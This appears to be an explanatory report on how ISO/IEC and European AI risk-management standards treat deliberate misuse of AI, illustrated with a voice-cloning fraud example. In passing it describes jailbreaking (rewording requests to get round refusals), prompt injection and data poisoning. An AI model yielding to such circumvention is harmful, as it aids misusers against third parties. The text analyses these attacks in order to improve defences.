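# How ISO/IEC and European harmonised AI risk-management standards treat intentional misuse

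## What are these standards, and what counts as intentional misuse?

A technical standard is a document from a recognised body that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a ladder or running a laboratory. Standards bodies have been writing them for artificial intelligence since the late 2010s. Several cover risk management, which means finding out what could go wrong with an AI system, judging how much it matters, and deciding what to do about it. Companies use standards to organise their work, reassure customers and, in the European Union, show that they obey the law.

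Intentional misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system or model to cause harm, such as using a chatbot to write fraudulent letters that seem to come from a bank or, far more seriously, using a model to help make a weapon. Formal standards could address it mainly in four documents. ISO/IEC 23894 gives international guidance on AI risk management. ISO/IEC 42001 sets international requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. ISO/IEC TS 25568, still a draft, covers the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The European draft prEN 18228 also covers AI risk management and is intended to support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

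### Who writes them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee 42 (SC 42) handles AI. ISO dates SC 42 to 2017 and lists the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) reports 49 participating national bodies, 26 observers and more than 800 experts. Some of these experts work for companies that build AI. Deussen's workshop slides, *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (2022), list him as editor of that standard, national standards officer for Microsoft in Germany, and liaison from the European AI committee to SC 42.

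That European committee, JTC 21, belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two standards organisations whose members come from 34 countries, including some outside the EU such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, JTC 21 adopts international standards from bodies such as SC 42 and also writes European ones to underpin EU law. In February 2024 it adopted ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on AI risk management, unchanged as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024). That September, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to publish, reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop the AI Act's risk-management standard jointly with ISO/IEC because of the particular European context. Europe therefore has both an adopted international standard and a draft of its own, which start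 from different ideas of risk.

Outsiders see little of this work while it goes on. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, explain that JTC 21's experts may not reveal what is in a working draft, and that buyers typically pay for the finished standard. Even a draft open for public comment can cost money. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German institute's edition of prEN 18228, is listed from 173.40 euros. Free previews are short. The one for ISO/IEC 23894 stops partway through clause 5, before the clause on risk identification. The one for prEN 18228 stops among the definitions in clause 3, so it shows the subclause on reasonably foreseeable misuse only as a heading in the table of contents. The EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the general problem of transparency on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards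 for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

### Guidance, certifiable requirements and harmonised standards

ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on what an organisation "should" do, and a company may follow all or part of it. Deussen stressed in his slides that it contains no requirements and offers no basis for certification.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets those requirements, and a companion document, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the auditors. The certificate covers how the company works and does not establish that any particular model is hard to misuse.

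TS 25568 will also be guidance. It is a technical specification (TS), which ISO and IEC use when a subject is still developing or full agreement on an international standard is not expected soon. Its announced scope covers risk sources, the stakeholders who face the risks, and guidance on analysing and treating those risks. The text reached stage 30.20, when national bodies begin to study a committee draft, on 8 May 2026, and ISO still lists it there (ISO/IEC, 2026).

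Unlike any of these, a harmonised standard can bring a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take a company that meets the standard to have met the legal requirements it covers. Pouget and colleagues describe how such a standard is made. The European Commission sends the standards organisations a formal request, and experts from the national bodies draft a text. The national bodies comment on the draft in a round called the enquiry, then vote on the revised version. If the vote succeeds, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission then assesses it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only once the standard is cited, and companies remain free to ignore the standard and work from the law itself.

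The draft of prEN 18228, dated May 2026, has reached the enquiry stage, and DIN took comments on it in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026. Any material on misuse in the draft is provisional, because the text can still change a good deal. Pouget and colleagues note that very negative comments can force a second enquiry, and that a working group sometimes settles a dispute by leaving the disputed material out.

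One standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management for providers of high-risk systems, has completed the whole process up to citation. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The rest were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. An "EN" prefix therefore doesn't show that a standard has legal effect. EN ISO/IEC 23894 has the prefix but is still voluntary guidance and has not been cited.

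### Two meanings of risk

The documents use the word "risk" in two senses, and the choice between them decides whose losses count.

ISO/IEC 23894 follows the clause structure of ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's own objectives. The effect can be good or bad, so even the chance that a product sells better than planned is a risk. Product-safety standards define risk more narrowly, as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The AI Act uses nearly the same words as this second definition, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows, and gives no formula for combining probability and severity.

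In his slides, Deussen compared several such definitions on three points: whether risk includes good outcomes, whether the definition concerns outcomes or the mechanics that lead to them, and whom the risk affects. On the third point, he placed ISO 31000 at one end of the scale, where the risk is to the organisation, and a definition from ISO/TR 2801, a technical report on protective clothing, at the other, where the harm is to the individual. He conjectured that the approaches differ in scope and focus but that their processes are comparable. That seems right as far as the steps go, since under either idea of risk somebody identifies risks, analyses them, compares them with a criterion and acts.

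The two senses of risk differ when misuse harms someone outside the company. Suppose a company sells a photo-editing app, and some customers use it to make fake intimate pictures of former partners. In the ISO 31000 sense, the company's risk is the effect on its objectives, for instance through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to an aim it has set itself, such as respect for privacy. In the product-safety sense, the risk is the probability that people suffer this abuse combined with the severity of the harm, whether or not the company loses money. Buying insurance, which Deussen listed among the ISO 31000 ways of treating risk, would reduce the company's exposure but would not protect the people in the pictures.

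ISO/IEC 23894 does take outsiders into account. Deussen's slides describe impacts on individuals, society and the environment as part of organisational risk management, and the standard's principles call for dialogue with outside groups about harms. But the standard considers harm to outsiders through the organisation's objectives, which the governing body sets along with the overall appetite for risk. In a note to clause 4, ISO/IEC (2023) warned that the rival definitions often cause confusion.

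The European draft fully adopts the product-safety view of risk. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the text of prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope clause excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". Even a company that had managed its risks very well under ISO/IEC 23894 would have to reassess them from the perspective of the people affected. The draft specifies no acceptable level of risk and instead requires providers to establish their own objective criteria for which risks are acceptable.

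### Careless use, deliberate misuse and attacks on the system

People use the word "misuse" for at least three different things.

Suppose a restaurant manager asks a chatbot which dishes on the menu contain nuts and prints the answer without checking it. A guest may fall ill, though nobody intended harm. This is careless use, and clearer instructions or an on-screen warning might well have prevented it.

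Using the app to make a fake intimate picture of a former partner is intentional misuse. The customer who does this has ordinary access, the app does what he tells it to do, and his purpose is to cause harm. A warning will not deter him because he already knows the use is wrong, and if the app refuses, he may reword his request.

A spammer might sign up for hundreds of email accounts and mark his own junk messages as "not spam" so that the provider's filter learns to let them through. This is data poisoning, or tampering with the data a system learns from, and its target is the system itself. Preventing it is mostly a matter of security, which here means checking where training data comes from and who can alter it.

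Intention separates the manager from the other two. The app's customer and the spammer differ in their target, because the customer uses a working system against a person, while the spammer makes the system work badly. Standards writers have divided their work along a similar line. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists prEN 18228 for risk management and a separate draft, prEN 18282, for the cybersecurity of AI systems.

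EU lawmakers drew comparable distinctions in 2026, when they amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Recital 12 of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits the ban on use to people and organisations that use AI systems for the purpose of producing such material, and excludes accidental generation. Recital 37, on the Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems, lists vulnerability to third-party attacks among the risks those requirements address.

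Misuse and attack sometimes overlap. Many AI systems refuse certain requests, and a user may attack this safeguard in order to misuse the system, by looking for wording that gets round the refusal. Practitioners call this jailbreaking. Recital 12 treats it as misuse and says that a provider's safeguards must take account of reasonably foreseeable ways of circumventing them, at least those that need no significant technical modification. This is sensible because the harm comes from what the system then produces for the user. The Act's wider term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, spans these categories, and a note in CEN-CENELEC's draft states that it can be intentional or unintentional.

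### The AI Act's two regimes

The AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models, and the two sets differ greatly in how they treat misuse.

A system counts as high-risk because of the use its provider intends for it. Some high-risk systems stand alone, and National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among their fields. Others are parts of products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because some of its users have bad intentions.

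The Act classes a model as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and other companies can build it into their own products. The most capable of these count as models with systemic risk, and their providers have extra duties to assess and reduce large-scale harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion elementary calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it must update the threshold as the technology changes.

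The two regimes apply from different dates. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The late arrival of standards was one of the reasons, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. These standards, including prEN 18228, support the high-risk rules, whereas the most serious cases of intentional misuse, such as help with a weapon, mainly concern the most capable general-purpose models.

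The four documents compare as follows in December 2026.

| Document | Type | Status | Addressee | Whose risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance | Published 2023; adopted in Europe 2024 | Organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI | The organisation's, with effects on people and society considered as part of it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system standard, certifiable | Published 2023 | Organisations that provide or use AI systems | The organisation's, plus a separate assessment of impacts on people and society |
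| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Guidance (technical specification) | Committee draft since May 2026 | Not named in the announced scope | Stakeholders across the life cycle of a generative AI system |
| prEN 18228 | Draft European standard, meant to become harmonised | Enquiry; German comment period closed 11 November 2026 | Providers of AI systems | People whose health, safety or fundamental rights the system may harm |

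## How does ISO/IEC 23894 identify risks, and where does a malicious user fit?

An organisation using ISO/IEC 23894 follows a series of steps, and a malicious user could come up at several of them. Suppose a small company sells an app that copies a person's voice from a short recording. Most customers use it to narrate videos, but a few use it to phone elderly people in the voice of a grandchild and ask for money. These callers pay for a subscription and use the app's ordinary features, without hacking it or tampering with its data.

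NIST, the US standards agency, notes in a comparison with its own AI risk framework that ISO/IEC 23894 takes its steps from ISO 31000 and adds AI context when needed. It often adds none. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) lists eight principles in a table, three of them with the remark "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". A later table, which CEN-CENELEC reproduced in the European edition, has the same remark beside an organisation's mission, governance and strategy. The clauses on risk evaluation and on monitoring and review each consist of a single sentence referring the reader to ISO 31000.

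Most of the new guidance concerns identifying and analysing risks. Readers have to buy the English text of those clauses, but Azerbaijan's standards institute, AZSTAND, has put a translation of the whole standard online, *İnformasiya texnologiyaları* (2024), and declares it identical to the international edition.

### Scope, context and criteria

A company first decides what its risk assessment will cover. Under clause 6.3, it should inventory the AI systems it develops or uses and consider their purpose. The voice company would list its app, with narration as the purpose.

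Next it considers who has a stake in the system. The list in AZSTAND's translation includes the organisation itself, its customers, partners and suppliers, end users, regulators, civil society groups, individuals and affected communities. The elderly people who answer the phone are on the list as individuals, although they have never used the app. Clause 6.2 warns that AI systems can affect more people than a company first expects. The callers are also on the list, as end users, and it does not distinguish them from honest customers.

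The company should also consider whether its AI systems could harm people, deny them essential services or violate their rights. The translation gives the example of a biased automated decision, where the system itself treats someone unfairly. The voice app, by contrast, works well, but a customer uses it to do harm.

Under ISO/IEC 23894, the company sets its risk criteria before it rates any risk. When setting them, it should try to understand the uncertainty in every part of an AI system, including the data, the software, the mathematical models and the human work of collecting and labelling data. Customers' intentions for the finished product are also uncertain, but the guidance on criteria does not mention them.

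One ISO 31000 criterion concerns combinations and sequences of risks, and ISO/IEC 23894 adds no specific guidance on it. This omission matters because misuse usually takes several steps. To deceive a grandparent with a cloned voice, for example, a caller has to find a recording of the grandchild, copy the voice, get the grandparent's number and tell a convincing story. The company providing the cloning tool can see only the copying, which looks the same as any other customer's. The problem is much more serious when the steps lead to a weapon.

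### Assets, risk sources, events, controls and consequences

Risk identification has five parts, each with its own subclause.

The company starts by identifying assets, which are things of value that could be harmed. AZSTAND's text sorts them by whose they are. An organisation has its data, models, AI systems, reputation and the trust people place in it. Individuals have their personal data, health, safety and privacy. Communities and societies have the environment and less tangible goods such as shared beliefs, public knowledge and equal access to education. This approach covers victims of misuse quite well. The grandchild's voice is personal data. The examples for individuals do not include money, but the list is open, so the company could add the grandparent's savings.

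Risk sources come next, and here the callers are harder to place. The subclause lists ten areas in which to look:

- the organisation
- processes and procedures
- management routines
- personnel
- the physical environment
- data
- the configuration of the AI system
- the environment in which it is deployed
- hardware, software, networks and services
- dependence on external parties

"Personnel" would cover a dishonest employee. "Dependence on external parties" suggests suppliers, such as a cloud company whose servers might fail. A reader could stretch the deployment environment to include the callers, since they are part of the setting in which the app is used, or add an eleventh area, since the list is explicitly open. ISO 31000 defines a risk source as anything that, alone or in combination with other things, can give rise to risk, and a fraudster meets that definition. A company may therefore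 record malicious customers as a risk source, although none of the listed areas names them.

The company is most likely to notice the callers in the third part, where it identifies events that could occur and what might result from them. It can draw on a dozen kinds of information, including scientific papers, market data, expert interviews and reports of incidents involving similar systems. If criminals have already used a competitor's app for phone fraud, an incident report should show it. The list also includes field trials, usability studies and simulations, but not red-teaming, in which testers act as malicious users and try to make the system do harm. A simulation could include a fraudster if somebody thought of it, but usability studies usually involve people who want to use the product properly. For a new kind of misuse with no recorded incidents, the company would depend largely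 on its experts' imagination.

The fourth part concerns controls, the measures already in place. The company should document them and consider how effective they are, paying particular attention to failures. The app might ask each customer to read a sentence aloud to prove that the voice is their own, and a caller could defeat this check by editing together old recordings of the grandchild. That would count as a failure of a control, as would a user talking a chatbot out of a refusal. But the subclause does not distinguish between a safeguard that breaks down by itself and one that somebody deliberately defeats.

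Finally, the company identifies consequences for itself, individuals, groups and society. It should take particular care to distinguish the groups that benefit from a technology from those it harms. For the voice company, the first group is its subscribers and the second is elderly people with telephones. Consequences for the company include repair time, lost opportunities, fines, customer disputes and damage to its image. If it cannot assess each effect on individuals and society precisely, it may consider these effects more generally, according to how serious they are.

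According to a note to this subclause, harm to individuals usually has consequences for the organisation too. If a product injures its user, the company may face liability claims and lower sales. This link is weaker for intentional misuse. A grandmother who loses her savings to a scam call is not the company's customer, and she probably doesn't know which app the caller used. A company that relied on complaints and lawsuits to learn of harm could miss the fraud for a long time.

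### Analysis, evaluation and treatment

In the analysis, a company estimates how serious and how likely each consequence is. AZSTAND's translation separates impacts on the business, on individuals and on society. For the impact on society, the company should consider how widely the system reaches different populations, including who uses it. This is one of the few places where the user's identity matters, but the example compares government use with private use, so it concerns the user's power rather than their intentions.

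The factors for estimating likelihood come closer to covering the callers. They include the number and importance of the risk sources, the frequency and severity of "threats", and the success or failure of controls. A company can count fraudsters as a threat, but the only motives listed are those of people inside the organisation. The external factors are geographical, social, economic and environmental. The analysis therefore has a clearer place for an employee with a grudge than for a stranger who buys the product to steal with it.

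ISO/IEC also advise organisations to estimate likelihood only where this helps them decide which risks to treat, since an estimate may be impossible or have a very large error. Likelihood is even harder to estimate when people change their methods after a safeguard stops them.

The company then compares its results with its criteria. ISO/IEC 23894 adds nothing to ISO 31000 on this step, so it won't help a company that has set no criterion for deliberate harm by customers.

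The treatment options suit misuse well enough. The voice company could avoid the risk by withdrawing the copying feature, or remove its source by closing the callers' accounts. It could make fraud less likely by checking who its customers are, or limit the consequences by marking the audio with a hidden signal that phone networks can detect. It could also make an informed decision to keep the risk. If the measures do not reduce the harm enough, the company should weigh the remaining risk against the benefits. The clause does not specify whose benefits count, which matters because the people who benefit from the app are seldom those who lose money to it.

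Clause 6.7, on records, lists the minimum information that an organisation should keep about each assessment, including the method, the assessors, the date and a description of the system's intended use. The list has no entry for unintended uses that the organisation can foresee. An organisation could easily add one, which would require assessors to consider such uses at least once.

### What the annexes list

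A busy reader is most likely to look at the annexes, because they turn the general process into lists. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a promotional article from ANSI, the American standards institute, reproduces both main lists in English.

Annex A lists eleven objectives. Five are safety, security, privacy, fairness and the system's effect on the environment. Three concern engineering: robustness, ease of maintenance, and having enough good data for training and testing. The other three are expertise in AI, accountability, and transparency, which the annex pairs with explainability.

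Several of these objectives have little to do with misuse. The voice company could train its app on excellent data, treat all accents fairly, save electricity, keep the software easy to maintain and explain exactly how it works, and the app would be just as useful to fraudulent callers. Robustness might even help them, because a robust system keeps up its performance in varying conditions. A robust app will copy a voice from a noisy recording as reliably for a fraudster as for a narrator.

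Under AI expertise, AZSTAND's text says end users should understand a system well enough to notice its mistakes and have the authority to overrule it. This treats the user as a safeguard against system faults. Under accountability, the text considers who should be accountable when an AI system takes over a task that a person used to perform. The annex advises developers and users to know the relevant laws, but it does not address who should be accountable when a customer uses the system to break them.

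A malicious user fits better under privacy and safety. The privacy entry says that the misuse or disclosure of personal data, such as health records, can harm the people concerned. This could cover the grandchild's voice. Safety means that a system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. Phone fraud endangers property, but the examples given are automated vehicles, manufacturing equipment and robots. A company that defines those conditions as the intended use can also call the app safe without considering fraud.

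Security is the objective that covers adversaries, at least by naming their methods. Besides ordinary information security, the entry mentions data poisoning, adversarial attacks and model theft. In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input to make the system get it wrong, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign. All three target the AI system or its owner. A company that followed this entry carefully would protect its app from thieves and saboteurs, but would have no reason to consider the callers.

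Annex B groups risk sources under seven headings.

| Risk sources in Annex B | What the group covers | Place for a malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of environment | Situations that designers cannot fully foresee, as in automated driving | Possible, if the company counts hostile people as part of the environment |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | Missing information and decisions that nobody can explain | Slight; too much openness can also create security risks |
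| Level of automation | Automated decisions and the handover of control to a person | None |
| Machine learning | Poor data, insecure data collection, systems that keep learning in use | Yes, for people who poison or manipulate data |
| System hardware issues | Faulty parts, memory errors, network failures | None |
| System life cycle issues | Flaws in design, testing, deployment, maintenance, reuse and retirement | The nearest fit, under unforeseen contexts and reuse |
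| Technology readiness | Unknown risks of immature technology, complacency about mature technology | None directly |

Two of the life-cycle entries come close to covering misuse. One is about flawed design processes, which may fail to predict the contexts in which people will use a system. The other is about repurposing. In AZSTAND's version, developers design a system to identify faces in photographs on social networks, and someone later uses it to look for crime suspects in surveillance footage. The problem the annex describes is that identifying a suspect requires more accuracy than tagging a friend. That concern is valid for honest reuse, but if a man used the same system to find out where a former partner now lives, greater accuracy would make things worse for her.

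Deussen, the standard's editor, summarised the causes of AI risk in his 2022 slides under the same seven headings. None of them refers to a person who intends harm. The ANSI article opens with a list of AI dangers that includes deepfakes, which it defines as made to impersonate people "for malicious purposes". It then presents the two lists from the standard, and neither has an entry that corresponds to that danger.

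The lists in ISO/IEC 23894 are not meant to be complete, and Annex B is only a sample. A general standard has to serve a hospital that schedules appointments as well as a company that copies voices, and the hospital would have no use for a long section on criminals. Under Annex C, an organisation should also build its own catalogue of potential risk sources and consult it for each new system, so a company that had once added "customers who intend fraud" would see that entry each time. Still, ISO/IEC recommend the ready-made list particularly to organisations that are assessing AI risks for the first time, which are the least likely to notice that something is missing from it.

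### Keeping track of uses and actors

The most promising advice on misuse is in the principles, which come before the risk management process. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to set up structures for identifying "emerging risks, trends, technologies, uses and actors related to AI systems". An actor can be anyone, including a criminal group that has discovered voice cloning. Developers should also track further uses of the systems they have built, and users can keep records of how they use them.

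Together these two pieces of advice would support a reasonable programme against misuse. The voice company could read fraud reports, follow discussions among criminals and look for suspicious patterns in its own accounts, such as a customer who copies fifty voices in a week. The text doesn't require such a programme, though, and because it gives no examples of "actors", a company could conclude that it had followed the advice by watching its competitors.

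ISO/IEC 23894 also acknowledges that a company can't always see what its customers do. Intellectual property, contracts and restrictions in particular markets can limit tracking. A company should record these limits in its risk process and update them when business conditions make that worthwhile. How much these limits matter depends on the product. If the app runs on the company's own servers, the company can see every voice that customers copy, unless it has promised not to look. If customers run the software on their own computers, the company may see nothing after the sale.

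AZSTAND's text has firmer advice on records and reporting for the period after release. An organisation should collect and verify information about its product in use, and review public information about similar systems. It should then check whether this information reveals a risk it had overlooked, or shows that a risk it once accepted is no longer acceptable. If so, it should revisit its earlier assessment. The voice company would probably record the callers through this process, some time after the first victims had lost their money. Relying on this process may be tolerable for common kinds of fraud, but it is a poor way to handle any misuse that could do very great harm the first time.

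### A separate draft for generative AI

Timing partly explains these omissions. The standard was already in its final ballot when Deussen gave his presentation on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its drafters had mostly been thinking about systems that classify, predict or steer, which can also be used for bad purposes but do not write convincing text for anyone who asks.

There is no sign yet of a revision to ISO/IEC 23894. A catalogue record from early 2026 shows the edition published on 6 February 2023, with no successor in preparation. The OECD policy database entry *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026), updated that July, still describes the standard as guidance to use alongside the 2018 edition of ISO 31000. ISO normally reviews its standards at least every five years, so the committee should have to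 consider whether to revise this one by 2028.

SC 42, the international AI committee, has instead taken up a separate document on generative AI, TS 25568. SAC, China's national standards body, proposed it in April 2024. The proposal form, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), lists the project leader as An Qing of Alibaba, which itself develops generative models. SC 42 then put the proposal to a vote under its own name from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025. ISO/IEC's ballot form of the same title (2024) repeats most of SAC's text.

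The proposers argued that existing standards left gaps. According to ISO's form, ISO/IEC 23894 provides no objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI, and its risk analysis is too coarse because it does not set out the specific consequences of generative AI risks or the factors that make them more or less likely. ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, has controls for designing and operating AI systems but none aimed at generative AI. No ISO standard identifies who is responsible for dealing with the risks.

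Misuse comes first in the form's list of concerns about the technology, though it is not itself one of these gaps. The proposers wrote that easy access to knowledge might help malicious users harm society without specialised training, and gave malware and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) knowledge as examples. In the same item, they wrote that easy access also makes research more productive. A company therefore cannot remove everything that might help a criminal without also taking it away from chemists and security engineers.

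### Catastrophic knowledge and malicious use

An outline of the document, dated 26 June 2024, accompanied the Chinese proposal and seems to be the latest public version of the text. The outline has eight objectives, compared with eleven in ISO/IEC 23894, and labels two of them as new: the accuracy of generated content and "No catastrophic threat to human, society and environment by generated knowledge".

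Under this second heading, the outline calls for full consideration of several possible effects of generated knowledge. It might lower the barrier to information about CBRN weapons. It might also strengthen hacking, malware and phishing, since generative systems can already, according to the outline, find weaknesses in hardware and software and write code to exploit them. Finally, it might let a malicious user produce false information at scale to deceive people. The annexes of ISO/IEC 23894 do not include these harms.

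The same objective also covers obscene content, the spread of uniform opinions and emotional entanglement between people and AI systems. Some of these may be serious, but they are not catastrophes like a chemical attack, and an organisation would need quite different measures against them. The outline also sets no threshold for a catastrophic threat. "Fully consider" is a weak instruction for the worst risks in the document, because a company can fully consider a danger and still go ahead.

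The outline then lists risk sources for each stage of a system's life. "Malicious use" has its own entry in the operating stage, next to generated content and lack of transparency. The entry explains that a generative system can write malware cheaply or help hackers to write it, and that people can use it for society-wide incitement and deception. The outline lists attacks on the system separately. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the system reads, is under the data a system receives in operation, and data poisoning is under continuous validation. The voice company's callers would finally be covered by a list, under malicious use.

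ISO's outline also mentions misuse at earlier stages, so a company following it would have reason to consider misuse well before it had any customers. The outline warns that when a system is first conceived, people may exploit its ability to create realistic content if the system's objectives are out of line with regulations and ethics. It also notes, as a risk of training data, that a system trained on private information could fabricate images of real people for malicious use.

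### Who should answer for malicious users

The most debatable passage in ISO's outline concerns responsibility. According to the outline, malicious users are difficult to manage at the level of the generative model, and managing them requires action by the companies that provide the platform, service or product. It would therefore be "unreasonable to make any single stakeholder accountable for the actions of malicious users".

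This makes sense. Suppose the voice company rents its model from a large developer. The developer receives recordings and returns copied voices, while the voice company knows who has paid, how often they use the app and whether anyone has complained. The voice company can also close an account within minutes. Holding only the developer responsible would leave out the company best placed to notice the fraud.

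But the argument is weaker when developers publish their models for anyone to download. No provider monitors a user who runs such a model on a private computer, so nobody else can make up for what the developer failed to do before publication. Shared responsibility can also leave the problem largely unaddressed if each company assumes that another is dealing with it.

A table in ISO's outline matches risk sources with the parties who face them, and for malicious use it lists AI providers and regulators. It lists the developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build, only at the design and development stage. At that stage, according to the outline, developers label examples of harmful requests and train the model to recognise them, and doing this badly can cause trouble later. The outline therefore includes a way to resist malicious users at the model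 level, although the passage on accountability points mainly to providers. A clearer text would state what each party should do about misuse, beginning with the developer.

### Empty clauses and a late timetable

ISO's outline has no text in the parts where its proposers had promised to improve on ISO/IEC 23894. The outline's clause on risk analysis has separate headings for assessing consequences and likelihood under each of the eight objectives, but all sixteen are empty, including the two for catastrophic threats. The clauses on treatment and controls are also blank. An outline is naturally incomplete, and these parts are the hardest to write, but a company would need them to do anything about malicious use after listing it.

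Work on the text began on 12 February 2025, according to *Information technology*, the project record of the German standards institute DIN. The Chinese proposers had hoped for a committee draft by 20 August 2025, but in ISO/IEC's records the document did not reach stage 20.00, where preparation of a first draft formally starts, until 21 July. The committee draft followed in May 2026, more than eight months late. SC 42's experts have presumably filled in many of the blank clauses by now, and may also have changed the passage on accountability.

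ISO's form set a publication target of January 2027, 17 months after the committee draft. If the remaining steps take as long as planned, the guidance will be published in about October 2027.

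## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require an organisation to do about deliberate misuse?

Unlike the guidance in ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that a company must meet to get a certificate. One of them concerns misuse.

Anyone can read the text of ISO/IEC 42001, because the Bureau of Indian Standards has put its edition online. That edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), is identical to the international standard published in December 2023.

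### From scope to statement of applicability

The company first sets the scope of its management system and writes it down. The scope determines which activities have to meet the requirements, and it can include all the company's AI products or only some of them.

Clause 4.1, which the standards shop iTeh reproduces in a free sample, requires an organisation to consider the intended purpose of its AI systems and determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. It has no similar requirement about people who might deliberately misuse those systems. A note suggests looking at laws that prohibit certain uses of AI, which could lead a careful organisation to consider deliberate misuse.

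The company then sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and the standard gives no minimum for them. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, but a note allows a company to use a product-safety definition instead. A company that did so would count harm to the victims of misuse directly.

Under clause 6.1.2, the company then identifies risks that help or hinder its AI objectives. It assesses how likely each risk realistically is and how it could affect the organisation, individuals and societies, then compares the results with its criteria. Because the company also chooses the objectives, it can miss many risks at this stage. For example, if its objectives are accurate answers and prompt service, a fraudster who gets accurate answers promptly does not hinder either objective.

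Clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation to decide how to treat the risks, determine which controls it needs, and compare them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any. It must justify each control it includes or leaves out in a statement of applicability. It may leave out a control if the risk assessment showed no need for it, so an organisation that never identified a risk can easily justify having no control against it. A designated manager must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk.

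### The clause on foreseeable misuse

ISO/IEC 42001 addresses misuse in clause 6.1.4, on the AI system impact assessment. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, this assessment must establish what could happen to individuals, groups and societies as a result of an AI system's "deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse".

An organisation cannot use its statement of applicability to exclude this duty, because the statement covers controls and the duty is in the main clauses. The organisation must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and whenever it proposes a significant change. It must document the results and consider them in the risk assessment. These requirements are firmer than anything in ISO/IEC 23894.

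The duty is also narrow. None of the standard's own 26 definitions explains "foreseeable misuse". The phrase covers careless use as well as deliberate harm, so a company that listed only careless mistakes could still present that list as its record of foreseeable misuse. The clause does not prescribe a method, so a company may gather three colleagues for an afternoon or hire specialists to attack the system for a month.

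The clause also does not oblige the company to reduce the harm it finds. The company must consider the result, but its own criteria for acceptable risk determine whether it has to act.

Annex B, which gives guidance on the controls, is weaker still. It advises companies to assess impacts based on a system's intended purpose and use, and lists "any reasonable foreseeable misuse" among the items to consider documenting. Although Annex B is formally part of the standard, a company can ignore its guidance without justifying the decision. An auditor might therefore find that a company has recorded possible consequences without describing the misuse that would cause them.

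### Controls that could bear on misuse

Annex A has 38 controls, and none of them mentions misuse. Several could still help against it.

| Control | What an auditor can check | What the control leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (A.5.2 to A.5.5) | The company has a process and keeps the results | How hard it looks for malicious uses |
| Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | The company has documented its tests and the criteria for using them | Whether any tester plays the part of a malicious user |
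| Monitoring and event logs (A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8) | The company monitors performance and keeps logs while the system is in use | Whether anyone searches the logs for abuse |
| Information for users (A.8.2) | Users receive the information the company considers necessary | Whether this includes rules against harmful use |
| Reports from outside (A.8.3) | People can report harm to the company | What the company does with a report |
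| Communication of incidents (A.8.4) | The company has a plan for informing users | Whether it also informs victims or the police |
| Responsible and intended use (A.9.2 to A.9.4) | The company has processes and objectives for responsible use | Whether these apply to customers |
| Allocation of responsibilities (A.10.2) | The company has divided duties among itself, suppliers and customers | Who has the duty to stop malicious users |

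A.9.4 comes closest to addressing deliberate misuse. It requires the organisation to ensure that people use the AI system according to its intended uses. An auditor will probably check whether the company's own staff follow the rules, because the stated objective of that group of controls is that "the organization uses AI systems responsibly". Taken literally, however, A.9.4 would also oblige a chatbot provider to prevent every customer from misusing the product.

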